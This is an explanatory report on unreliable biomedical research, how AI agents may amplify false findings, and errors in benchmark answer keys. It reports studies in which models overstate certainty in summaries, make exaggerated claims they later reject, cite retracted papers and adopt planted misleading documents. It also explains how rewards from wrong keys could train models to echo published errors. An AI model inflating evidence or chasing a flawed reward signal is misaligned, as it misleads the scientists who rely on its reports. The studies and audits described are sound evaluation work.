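Samuel Rodriques, who co-founded FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI agents for research, counts false findings as only one of three problems with the literature. *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists* (Duoto, 2025) quotes him as saying that biomedical literature "does not lend itself to summarization in textbooks", is "unreliable by commission" and is "unreliable by omission". Commission presumably refers to wrong findings, and omission to results and details that authors never publish. The complaint about textbooks seems to be about biology itself. Physicists can often replace thousands of measurements with one equation, but much of biology consists of separate facts that hold only in certain cells under certain conditions. Rodriques has a stake in this criticism because FutureHouse's tools read papers for scientists, but there is good independent evidence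 of omission.

Much of that evidence comes from replications that never got started. The cancer project's team had planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers, nearly four times as many as they finished. In Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, they explain what went wrong:

- They could not write a complete protocol for any of the 193 experiments from the paper alone.
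- The data needed to calculate the original effect size were public for only four experiments. For 68 percent, the team could not get them even after asking the authors.
- The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 percent of the experiments. For 32 percent, they gave no help or did not reply.
- Once work began, about two-thirds of the reviewed protocols needed changes before the experiment would run, and the team could make only some of those changes.

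For 27 percent of the experiments, the original paper showed only representative images or graphs, such as a photograph of one tumour slice that its authors considered typical. Such an image can show that a treated tumour looked different, but not how large the difference was on average, how much it varied or how many slices did not show it. Begley and Ellis noticed the same habit in the papers that Amgen could not confirm. Those papers often presented the result of a single experiment, and some of their authors admitted choosing experiments that supported their hypothesis but did not reflect the whole dataset.

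The missing details were often basic metadata, meaning information about how the scientists obtained their data. Some papers did not report how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse, where they injected them, or on which day they measured the result. Catalogue numbers for chemicals were also missing. Without such details, a second laboratory has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, the result can look like a failed replication.

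Other conditions go unreported because the scientists don't know that they matter. Rodriques's laboratory once got misleading results because a broken gasket was leaking a chemical into its cell cultures. *AI for Science*, an essay in the biotechnology newsletter Codon, mentions two laboratories, in Boston and Berkeley, that spent a year working out why identical protocols gave them different results. Scientists also learn through practice what a healthy culture looks like or how gently to treat a tissue, but they put little of this in their methods sections.

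The cells used in an experiment may be mislabelled. Laboratories share lines of cancer cells, and a fast-growing line can contaminate and replace a slower one. The most notorious contaminant is HeLa, which came from a cervical tumour, so a paper about "liver cancer cells" may describe cervical cancer cells instead. Serge Horbach and Willem Halffman estimated in 2017 that more than 32,000 papers had reported work on misidentified cells. Another laboratory using the same mislabelled line could replicate such a result and still be wrong about the disease.

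Antibodies cause similar trouble. Biologists use them to find a particular protein in a sample, but some also attach to other proteins, and some fail to detect the intended one. In 2023 Riham Ayoubi and colleagues tested 614 commercial antibodies for 65 human proteins, partly by using cells that lacked the target protein. More than half failed in at least one standard use.

Finally, many negative results are never published. Kane and Kimmelman cite an estimate that scientists eventually publish only 58 percent of animal studies. Codon describes a Stanford analysis of 221 survey experiments in social science, which found that journals published 62 percent of the experiments with strong results but only 20 percent of those with null results. If twenty laboratories test a useless compound at the 5 percent significance threshold, on average one will see an effect by chance. If the other nineteen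 don't publish their results, readers see only the positive paper and have no reason to doubt it.

Some biological records are better than this. The Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, holds measurements in a standard format, so a forecaster should not apply replication rates from cancer papers to it.

### Papers that nobody did the research for

Paper mills are businesses that produce fake or largely fake scientific papers and sell authorship to researchers who need publications. Many of these papers follow a template in which only the gene, molecule or cancer type changes.

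The largest estimate for cancer research comes from Baptiste Scancar, Jennifer Byrne and colleagues. They trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles and used it to screen about 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The model flagged roughly 261,000, or 9.9 percent. The flagged share rose steeply over the period, including in the most cited tenth of journals.

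A flagged paper is worded like known fakes, but it may not be fake. Suppose the model catches 90 percent of fakes but also flags 5 percent of honest papers. Then it would flag the observed 9.9 percent if about 6 percent of papers were fake. The model may also miss fakes that don't follow known templates. Older evidence from images gives a similar order of magnitude. Codon cites a study of 20,621 papers published between 1995 and 2014 in which nearly 4 percent had problematic figures, and at least half of those showed signs of deliberate manipulation.

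Fakes on this scale lower the overall estimate only modestly. If 40 percent of genuine papers replicate and 10 percent of all papers are fabricated, 36 percent of the total will replicate. The effect is probably larger for obscure genes and molecules, where a few fakes may make up most of the literature. The cancer replication project provides little evidence about this, because it selected influential papers from 2010 to 2012.

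### From replication rates to a usable range

A failed replication does not show that the original finding was false. The replication may have missed a real effect by chance, the replicating team may have made a mistake, or the effect may depend on a condition that nobody recorded. Even after their replication work, Errington and colleagues say they definitively understand "precisely zero of the original findings".

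We can correct for some of the true effects that replications miss. Suppose that replications detect 87 percent of true effects, as the cancer project's calculations implied, and that 2.5 percent of false ones come out significant in the right direction by chance. The observed success rate of 43 percent then implies that about 48 percent of the original effects were real. But the 87 percent figure is based on the original effect sizes, which were clearly too large. If replications of these weaker effects had only 60 percent power, about 70 percent of the originals would be real. Many of the findings may therefore be true but too weak to be useful, and a company looking for a drug target would be disappointed whether an effect was false or just weak.

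The samples may also make the literature look more reliable than it is. Editors at the journal eLife, which published the project's 17 full replication studies, judged that five had reproduced important parts of the original, six had mixed results, two were impossible to interpret and four had failed. Kane and Kimmelman count half of the mixed results as successes, which gives 8 of 17, or 47 percent. They suspect this is generous, because laboratories with doubts about their own work may have been less willing to help. If every unfinished study among the 50 originally planned counts as a failure, the rate is 8 of 50, or 16 percent. That is best read as a lower limit, since an experiment that never took place can't show that the original result was wrong.

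They also estimate how far a positive preclinical paper should change someone's mind. If 10 percent of hypotheses are true, and 47 percent of those with positive papers are true, a positive paper multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by eight. If the second figure is 16 percent, it multiplies them by only 1.7, which is hardly worth acting on.

Reliability also differs between fields. Researchers reviewed 400 older papers on the immune system of fruit flies, comparing about a thousand claims with later work and repeating some experiments themselves. Later evidence supported roughly 60 percent of the claims and clearly contradicted fewer than 10 percent. This test is less strict than direct replication, because a different method can support the same claim. Fruit-fly laboratories also share standard stocks and build on each other's results quickly, which may help them catch errors.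 Results were worse in some other fields. Errington and colleagues cite a project on spinal cord injury in which only 2 of 12 replications clearly confirmed the original, and *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* reports a replication rate of 28 percent.

Unreliable research can affect patients. An institute that studies the nerve disease ALS tested more than 100 potential drugs in a mouse model in which earlier researchers had reported benefits, and none worked. Eight of the compounds also failed in clinical trials, which involved thousands of participants.

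A forecaster should therefore use different ranges for different kinds of claim. These ranges are judgements based on the evidence above:

| Claim | Defensible range |
|---|---|
| Another laboratory would broadly reproduce a striking, unconfirmed preclinical cancer finding | 20 to 50 percent |
| The effect at least goes in the reported direction | 65 to 85 percent |
| A claim holds up in a field where laboratories regularly test each other's work | 50 to 80 percent |

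For the first row, 35 to 40 percent is a reasonable central estimate. Amgen's 11 percent is lower because its scientists chose unusually novel papers and set a harder test. A forecaster can raise the estimate for a large effect that independent laboratories have confirmed by different methods, and lower it for a small effect found in a few animals without blinding. Expert opinion may help a little. In the Brazilian project, researchers' predictions correlated with the results, but Kane and Kimmelman cite an earlier study in which preclinical researchers could not tell which experiments would replicate.

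The range matters most when an idea depends on several findings. If a proposed treatment relies on three unconfirmed results, and they are independent, the chance that all three hold up is between 0.8 percent (0.2³) and 12.5 percent (0.5³). A laboratory can check each result before building on it, but such projects at Bayer took six to twelve months on average and sometimes occupied three or four people full time.

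## How unreliable papers affect what AI systems learn and conclude

A company may spend six months or more checking a published finding before building on it. An AI agent can read the paper in seconds and use the finding without checking it, so its conclusions can include false findings. Researchers have tested several of the points where this could happen and found that language models often accept errors or overstate the evidence, but also catch many of these mistakes when asked to check.

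### The path of one false claim

Return to the enzyme that is overactive in some lung tumours, and suppose that blocking it does nothing to slow them. One laboratory gets a positive result by chance and publishes it. Several others find no effect and publish nothing. The false claim could then spread in five steps:

1. Developers train a language model on text that includes the paper and the reviews that repeat it. The model learns to associate the enzyme with tumour growth, and its training text never mentions the failed experiments.
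2. A researcher asks an agent for evidence that blocking the enzyme slows lung tumours. The search system ranks documents by how closely they match the query, so it favours papers that make the claim in similar words.
3. The agent summarises what it found. The paper reported slower growth in two cell lines, but the summary states that blocking the enzyme slows lung cancer.
4. The agent drafts several research proposals, and a second language model scores them. If this automated judge rewards fluency and novelty, a confident proposal about the enzyme beats a cautious one.
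5. The researcher publishes the winning proposal as a paper, with a computer analysis but no new experiment. The next agent to search for the enzyme finds two papers in its favour.

Repetition of this kind can make weak evidence look overwhelming. By Kane and Kimmelman's higher estimate, one positive paper multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by eight, which raises a 10 percent chance to 47 percent. If two AI-written papers repeat the claim and a reader mistakes them for independent experiments, the reader will multiply by eight three times and reach 98 percent.

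Scientists relied on unreliable papers long before they had AI. Begley and Ellis found that some of the cancer papers Amgen could not reproduce had led to hundreds of later papers, which built on the original finding without testing it. Some of the original papers had also led to clinical studies.

### Chauhan's model of the bias

In June 2026 Chauhan proposed a way to put numbers on this process. It starts with the "null result gap", which measures how much more successful a field looks than it is:

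null result gap = share of published claims presented as positive − share of published claims that hold up

Chauhan assumes that psychology papers present about 92 percent of their claims as positive. When researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, about 36 percent of the findings held up, so the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan also gives rough gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, without showing the subtraction for either. The drug discovery figure relies partly on the misquoted Amgen result, and correcting that error would widen the gap.

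The gap, despite its name, is a poor guide to how far missing null results should lower a reader's trust in a positive paper. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, experiments gave 125 positive results, of which 80 were true. If journals publish only those 125, all of the published claims are positive and 64 percent are true, so the gap is 0.36. If they publish all 1,000 results, 12.5 percent of the claims are positive and 10 percent of the hypotheses are true, so the gap shrinks to 0.025. But each positive paper still has the same 64 percent chance of being right, and that is the figure a forecaster needs to judge whether a particular drug target is real.

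Chauhan then assigns a multiplier to each of three steps in an AI system and multiplies them to get an "amplification index" of 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18. Chauhan calls the multipliers first-order estimates and says that they are not direct measurements. The evidence behind them is only loosely related to what they are supposed to represent:

| Step | Multiplier | Evidence Chauhan cites | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
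| Retrieval | 1.4 | Researchers published strong results more often than null ones, by 40 percentage points | The gap already includes publication bias, so the model counts it twice |
| Writing the summary | 1.3 | Language models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases | A broader claim is not always a more positive one |
| Automated judging | 1.2 | GPT-4 favoured the answer shown first in about 30 percent of comparisons | A preference for the first answer is not a preference for positive findings |

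For retrieval, Chauhan also cites evidence that authors tend to leave negative findings out of their abstracts, where search systems look for them. This evidence is more relevant, but it does not yield a multiplier of 1.4 either.

Chauhan argues that the multipliers' exact values don't matter, because even three multipliers of 1.1 would give an amplification of 1.33. But the model requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so it can't show a reduction. Representing an agent that checked its sources and threw out the weak ones would require a multiplier below 1.

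The index also has two definitions. Chauhan first defines it as the product of the multipliers, 2.18, and later multiplies that by the psychology gap to get 1.22. A difference between two shares can't exceed 1, but Chauhan interprets 1.22 as meaning that the bias has reached saturation. Applying the 2.18 instead to the odds that a claim appears positive raises the share of positive claims from 92 to 96 percent and the gap from 0.56 to 0.60. The increase is small because almost all the claims in the literature were already positive. Forecasters should therefore not double any estimate of bias based on this model, although its list of steps is a sensible guide to what researchers should measure.

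### Experiments on each step

Training is the step with the least direct evidence. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a good test of whether models inherit the literature's optimism. Researchers would describe 200 to 500 completed clinical trials to several models without revealing the outcomes, then check whether the models overestimate the chance of success. The paper presents this inherited optimism as a hypothesis and has no results yet.

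Retractions are easier to study because journals' withdrawals are publicly recorded. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three downloadable models, without web access, about 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention. The models identified 12 to 18 percent of them as retracted. They labelled ordinary papers as retracted in about 0.1 percent of answers, so they had learned some information about the retractions, but their answers seldom reflected it.

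In mid-2025, many AI tools still handled retracted papers poorly, even when they could search for papers. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, with five questions about each. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not answer all five correctly for any paper. Each tool's topic overviews included between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers without a warning. Chauhan cites another study, in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers.

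Chatbots can also wrongly label papers as retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on a list that included 50 retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's other papers, but only about 4.5 percent of papers by other people with the same surname and initial. This suggests that their answers depended partly on who wrote the paper.

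These results are more than a year old, and developers could fix much of the problem by checking every reference against a database of retractions. But this check would miss most findings that fail to replicate, because journals rarely retract a paper for that reason.

Other researchers planted false information for agents to find. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) produced 5,933 misleading documents for *Is Deep Research Reliable?* and tested research agents, including Google's Gemini Deep Research, on them. The agents sometimes adopted the false conclusions, and checks before and after the research reduced this but did not stop it. In *DRNoise* (2026), a similar test, agents could accept an attractive direct answer and return a wrong conclusion with good citations, even when accurate records were available. Planted documents are a harsh test because they are written to mislead. But they are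 also too easy in one respect, because the agents could have found the truth by looking further, while for many false findings in biology nobody has published the contrary result.

The evidence on summaries is stronger. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that make a finding sound more general:

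- A statement about the patients in a study becomes a statement about patients in general.
- The past tense becomes the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" turns into "the drug reduces pain".
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation to act on it.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases when summarising research. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in experts' summaries. Explicitly asking the models for accuracy roughly doubled those odds. The Claude models did best, with conclusions that were not significantly broader than those in the original texts. The study did not check whether the broader conclusions were true, so these figures measure only how faithful the summaries were to the text.

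Newer models have the same tendency. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to reword single sentences without changing their meaning. Up to 75 percent of the outputs expressed a different degree of certainty, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One radiology report listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for a shadowless area behind the breastbone, and the model presented it as the explanation. In medical text, repeated rewording made the problem worse. One Claude model raised the certainty in 20 percent of examples after one rewording and in 40 percent after five. This matters for agents because they often pass summaries from one step to the next.

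An AI system may also overrate a paper's findings if it reads only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model on a small set of journals and found that it usually rated a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion. An agent that can't get past a journal's paywall may see only the abstract.

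Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people also inflate about 30 percent of scientific findings when they report them in the media. An AI summary may therefore be no worse than a press release, but a scientist choosing a drug target would normally read the paper itself.

There is less evidence about how well automated judges catch unreliable papers. Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess, 30 times each, the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or critics had questioned. According to Retraction Watch, none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problems, and ChatGPT rated some of the retracted papers highly. A judge with that weakness would let an agent build on unreliable papers. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, no existing benchmark covers every step from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

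### Whether AI can predict which findings will hold up

An AI system that could tell good findings from bad ones would not need a reliable literature. One way to test whether AI systems can do this is to have them forecast which findings will replicate. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reports that the combined forecasts of several language models can match or approach those of human crowds. But most research on predicting experiments comes from the social sciences, where a study is often a questionnaire that a reader can fully understand from the text. The result of a cancer experiment may depend on a mislabelled cell line or an antibody that attaches to the wrong protein, which the text may not reveal.

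*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models and human experts could predict the results of 405 biology, chemistry and physics experiments from descriptions of their set-ups. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025. The models were right 14 to 26 percent of the time and the experts about 20 percent, but the experts were much better at judging which of their predictions were reliable. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent at every level of confidence.

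Experts' ability to tell which results they already know is more useful for choosing experiments than a few points of accuracy, because it lets them skip those experiments. Background facts chosen by experts improved the models' accuracy by about 3 points, while facts the models supplied themselves often reduced it. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are about a year old, so current models may do better.

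Any such test must also rule out the possibility that a model is remembering the outcomes. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked models to predict whether Phase 3 cancer trials would be completed, and found that the models recognised most of the trials and recalled many of the outcomes. For trials that ended after the models' training, the best model would still rank a completed trial above an uncompleted one 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is real skill, but a trial can be completed without showing that the drug works.

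### Why the harm may be limited

Careful scientists also learn from an unreliable literature, and they cope by comparing papers, looking for contradictions, examining methods and checking the underlying data. AI agents can do all of this much faster, but the evidence that they do it well is mixed.

Agents can compare more papers than a person can, and one system, PaperQA2, has found contradictions between papers. But comparison helps only if the contrary evidence has been published, and *DRNoise* found that agents don't consistently look for it or act on it.

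The evidence on whether AI models can judge a paper's methods is mixed. Thelwall asked the same three models whether ordinary papers contained clear errors in their methods. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, flagged such errors in 97 to 100 percent of the papers in every journal, which is too many to help anyone decide which papers to trust. Thelwall checked the reported errors for 30 papers and considered only two plausible.

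Larger and newer models appear to do better. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems whether particular research questions were still open. In ordinary answers, the systems made 43 claims that a cited paper had answered the question or come very close, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When Zyskind had the same models check each paper separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. The questions came from papers on language models, so the result may not carry over to biology.

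So the models could recognise most of their own exaggerations but made them anyway. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open, but their ordinary answers differed more from those judgements. When the answer was built from the separate checks, the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that plainly said an open question was open rose from 8 to 95 percent. Much of the damage at the summary step may therefore come from how developers design their agents, which they can change quickly.

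Reanalysis of raw data has the best results. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 20 published papers based on a US cancer registry, along with the data. The agent reproduced 77.4 percent of the papers' 2,190 individual claims. Most of the failures came from missing or revised data, and about a ninth came from the agent's errors. The researchers then had AI agents try other reasonable analyses, which changed an important conclusion in 9.5 percent of the fully reproduced findings. Experts reviewed ten of these cases and dismissed nine, leaving one for further study, so the papers were more reliable than the agents' warnings implied.

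*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) used language models to reanalyze 180 studies. The models produced a usable estimate for 169 and reached the original conclusion in 80 percent of those, but closely matched the original effect size in only 24 percent. Where human analysts had also redone the work, the models agreed with the original papers about as often as the humans did.

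Reanalysis works only when the data exist and describe what the authors think they describe. The cancer replication team found that data from laboratory experiments are seldom public. And if a laboratory grew the wrong cells, an agent that reanalyzes its data will get the same wrong answer. Reanalysis is therefore a strong reply for registries and large public datasets, but a weak one for the preclinical experiments on which most new cancer drugs depend.

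Quick, easy analysis can also create false findings. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same US health survey. They told one to show that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to show no connection. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first found that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower, a statistically significant but tiny difference. The second found almost no association.

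The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the same units, the second agent's margin of error runs from 0.05 points lower to 0.06 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. Because the agents were following instructions, the experiment shows how easily a researcher could obtain a desired answer, but not how often agents would seek one unprompted.

Fa and Culjak propose that agents spend their effort trying to refute their own findings. Every claim based only on data analysis would come with the agent's best attempt to refute it, for example by testing other explanations or different choices of patients. Journals would require the code, and reviewers would run their own agents against the main claim. Scientists have long known they should do this but preferred to spend the time on their next paper, whereas an agent can do it at almost no cost.

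A system called POPPER already works roughly like this. It designs a series of tests that could disprove a hypothesis and combines the results in a way that limits false positives. Fa and Culjak report that it performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. However, it runs its tests on existing databases, so it can't discover that the original measurement was wrong. In the enzyme example, an agent could find that patients with high enzyme activity don't die sooner, which would be a useful warning, but someone would still have to run an experiment to find out whether blocking the enzyme slows a tumour.

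### When more papers do not mean more progress

Even accurate AI systems could slow science down if they mainly help people publish more. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or declined. For example, 90 percent of the discoveries that won Nobel prizes in 1970 had been published in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 only half had. Such measures are crude, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one index of research "disruptiveness" does not count AlphaFold as disruptive.

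They suggest that the growing number of papers may itself be one cause of slow progress. Scientists can read only so much, so when there are more papers they stick to the famous ones, and new ideas go unnoticed. Universities also reward people for publishing often, which favours safe projects. If so, using AI to write papers faster would do little to speed up progress, because writing speed isn't the bottleneck.

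Checking published findings is one bottleneck in drug research. Suppose companies can check 100 findings a year and 40 percent of published findings are sound, so they confirm 40. If AI doubles the number of papers but the sound share falls to 30 percent, the number of sound findings in print rises by 50 percent, yet the same 100 checks confirm only 30. To reverse that loss, AI would have to help companies choose what to check or speed up the checking.

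Research output seems to be rising. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) describes an analysis of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5 percent. In another analysis, of two million preprints, researchers who used language models posted up to 60 percent more manuscripts. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the tools may not explain all of the difference. The second analysis also found that among papers written with AI, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published, whereas complex prose used to go with a higher chance of publication. Good writing is now a less reliable sign of good research, which is a problem for any judge that rewards fluency.

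Using AI to polish a paper does not make its findings false. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, cites estimates that up to 22 percent of computer science papers contained AI-assisted writing by September 2024, and most of those probably reported real work. Invented references are more worrying. Chauhan cites GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, which counted 100 references to nonexistent sources that reviewers had missed in 51 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

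Chauhan fears a loop in which new models learn from papers that older models wrote. In experiments, models trained repeatedly on their own output lost the rarer parts of the original data, which in science might be failed replications and careful qualifications. This is still an analogy, since nobody has measured such a loss in the biomedical literature. Developers could reduce the risk by labelling AI-written papers and tracing each claim back to the experiment behind it, so that ten papers about one experiment count as one piece of evidence.

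A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that it describes the AI of 2025, while the leaders of AI companies are forecasting much more capable systems. The objection is fair if the essay is used as a forecast for 2036. Better systems could find errors as fast as they produce papers, and the essay mentions two projects that already use AI to look for mistakes in published work. But journals and universities would have to reward error-checking, and they change more slowly than AI models do. Until they do, forecasters should judge whether AI is speeding up biology by counting confirmed findings and ignoring the number of papers.

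## Testing AI systems when the published answer may be wrong

Confirmed findings take years to accumulate, so a forecaster who wants to know what AI systems can do today has to look at benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare these systems. In biology, the answer keys often contain errors from published papers.

### Why biology questions are hard to grade

Metformin, a common pill for type 2 diabetes, works much better in some patients than in others. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes how researchers tried to find out why. In 2011 one group reported a gene variant that predicted who would respond. The result held up in two sets of patients and had a plausible mechanism. A year later, the Diabetes Prevention Program, a large US trial, tested the same variant in people at high risk of diabetes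 and found no effect. Other researchers then pooled five sets of patients and concluded that the effect was real but smaller than the 2011 paper reported.

The accepted answer to a benchmark question asking whether this variant predicts the response to metformin would have been "yes" in 2011, "probably not" after the trial and "yes, slightly" after the pooled analysis. A system that answered "yes, slightly" from the start would have been marked wrong at least once. This could have happened without any of the researchers making a mistake, because people who are only at risk of diabetes may respond differently from people who have it. Biological data are often so noisy that a small difference in the choice of patients or analysis changes the conclusion.

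Researchers could also have approached the question by comparing the gut bacteria of patients who responded with those of patients who did not. Both methods are reasonable, so an examiner can't fairly mark down either. The most valuable questions have no answer key. For example, biologists still aren't certain which molecule metformin mainly acts on. An AI system that worked this out would be very useful, but nobody could grade its answer without new experiments.

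### What a faulty key does to a score

If 20 of the published answers in a 100-question benchmark are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 80, while one that repeats the 20 errors and gets the rest right scores 100.

Real systems fall between these extremes:

score = (share of correct keys × accuracy on those questions) + (share of wrong keys × how often the system repeats the error)

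One system might give the true answer to 90 percent of the questions and never repeat a published error. It would score 0.8 × 90 = 72. Another might be right on only 70 percent of the questions with correct keys but repeat 16 of the 20 errors, which would also give it 56 + 16 = 72. Yet the second system answers at most 60 questions correctly, compared with 90 for the first.

Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. When the best system scores 20, a few wrong answers in the key hardly affect the ranking. Near 80, a system that answers correctly has almost no room to raise its score, and a competitor can overtake it only by matching the key's errors. A forecaster who extended the trend in scores would wrongly conclude that progress had stalled, when scores had levelled off because systems already matched the key wherever it was right.

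Developers also use questions like these to train models. Unlike in a test, a wrong answer key in training makes the model itself worse. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question many times, and training makes the answers that earn a reward more likely. Suppose the model gives the true answer in seven attempts out of ten and the published error, which the key marks as correct, in the other three. Only those three earn the reward, so after enough training the model will give the published error nearly every time.

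The model could also learn a more general habit of predicting what the authors wrote instead of reporting what the data show. With the key above, predicting what they wrote can earn 100 rewards, while reporting the data earns at most 80. If the errors are random, the model can only memorise them one by one. But errors in the biomedical literature lean towards large, positive results, and a model could learn that pattern and apply it to new data. This argument is based on how training works, not on a measured effect.

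### How many answers are wrong in a well-known exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that experts in many subjects wrote to test AI systems. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4 percent of the answers overall and about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25 percent if one dissenting expert is enough to count as disagreement.

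Outside audits found problems on a similar scale. FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI tools to check the exam's biology and chemistry answers and judged about 29 percent to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse compared the answers with published papers, which can also be wrong, so some of the answers it rejected may be correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

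The way the exam was built probably made this worse. Its organisers kept questions that leading models failed to answer, and a question with a wrong answer key is very likely to pass that filter. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 80 percent of the other 95. The organisers discard those 76 and keep 19 sound questions, along with all 5 faulty ones unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the key. Wrong keys then make up 21 percent of the exam, and any benchmark that selects for difficulty in this way will accumulate errors too.

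Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to repair the exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Almost three-quarters of the questions were therefore revised or left uncertain, but some revisions corrected only the worked solution, and many of the uncertain questions may be fine. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, 38 percent had a wrong answer.

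GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14 to 52 percent on questions where the team had corrected the wording or the answer, and from 33 to 43 percent over the whole exam. The original exam may therefore have understated the model's ability by about ten points. However, part of the gain could be circular, because the reviewers consulted leading models' answers when looking for faulty questions.

If between 18 and 29 percent of the original biology answers are wrong, a perfect system should score between 71 and 82 percent against them. A score close to 100 percent would be suspicious, because a system could reach it only by having seen the answer key or by making the same mistakes.

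### Four ways to get a better key

Developers of biology benchmarks have tried several ways to get answers that depend less on a single paper. The descriptions below are based on Anthropic's account. Anthropic developed BioMysteryBench, so it has an interest in the comparison.

| Approach | Example | Where the answers come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade against scientists' conclusions | BixBench | Scientists' own analyses of real datasets | The key includes their subjective choices |
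| Simulate a laboratory | SciGym | A mechanism that programmers built into the simulation | Skill in a simulation may not carry over to real data |
| Ask about known facts of the data | BioMysteryBench, CompBioBench | Records of how scientists produced or altered the data | Someone must be able to settle the answer beforehand |
| Predict unpublished measurements | CASP, a protein-folding competition | Experiments that competitors haven't seen | Each competition covers a narrow task |

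BixBench accepts any method that leads to the scientists' conclusion. That is fair to a system with an unusual approach, but it would not have helped with metformin, where the conclusion was in dispute. In SciGym, an AI system designs and runs simulated experiments to find a hidden mechanism. This avoids such disputes because the programmers know exactly what they hid. Real cells, however, contain mechanisms that no programmer knows about, and biologists do research to find them.

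Researchers can test AI systems on real, messy data by asking about known facts rather than what the data mean for medicine. For example, a scientist switches off a gene in some cells and measures the activity of all the other genes. The benchmark's author removes the labels and asks which gene was switched off. The answer comes from the laboratory's records, so it doesn't depend on the scientist's conclusions in a later paper. But the records must be correct. If the laboratory unknowingly grew the wrong cells, the answer key would be wrong for a question about which organ they came from.

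CASP, where AlphaFold first showed its strength, has the most trustworthy kind of answer key because the answers are unpublished, so models cannot have memorised them. Measurements that are already public offer less protection against memorisation. ProteinGym, for instance, compares predictions about mutations with laboratory data instead of expert opinion, but those data may have been in a model's training set. A forecaster should give most weight to predictions of new measurements, when they exist for the relevant task, and then to questions about known facts.

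### BioMysteryBench

Anthropic asked experts to write questions about biological datasets, mostly DNA and RNA sequences. A system might have to name a switched-off gene, work out which two samples came from the parents of a third, or identify the virus that infected a patient, which a separate laboratory test had confirmed. It can install software, search biological databases and use any method, because only the final answer counts. Each expert also had to show that the data contained the signal needed to answer the question. Showing this is much easier than finding the answer from scratch, so experts could set questions that they might not have been able to solve themselves.

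Up to five experts then tried each question. At least one expert solved each of 76 questions in the final set of 99, and none solved the other 23. There were originally 27 unsolved questions, but Anthropic removed four that turned out to be faulty. Even this careful method therefore produced some bad questions, and they were concentrated among the hardest ones.

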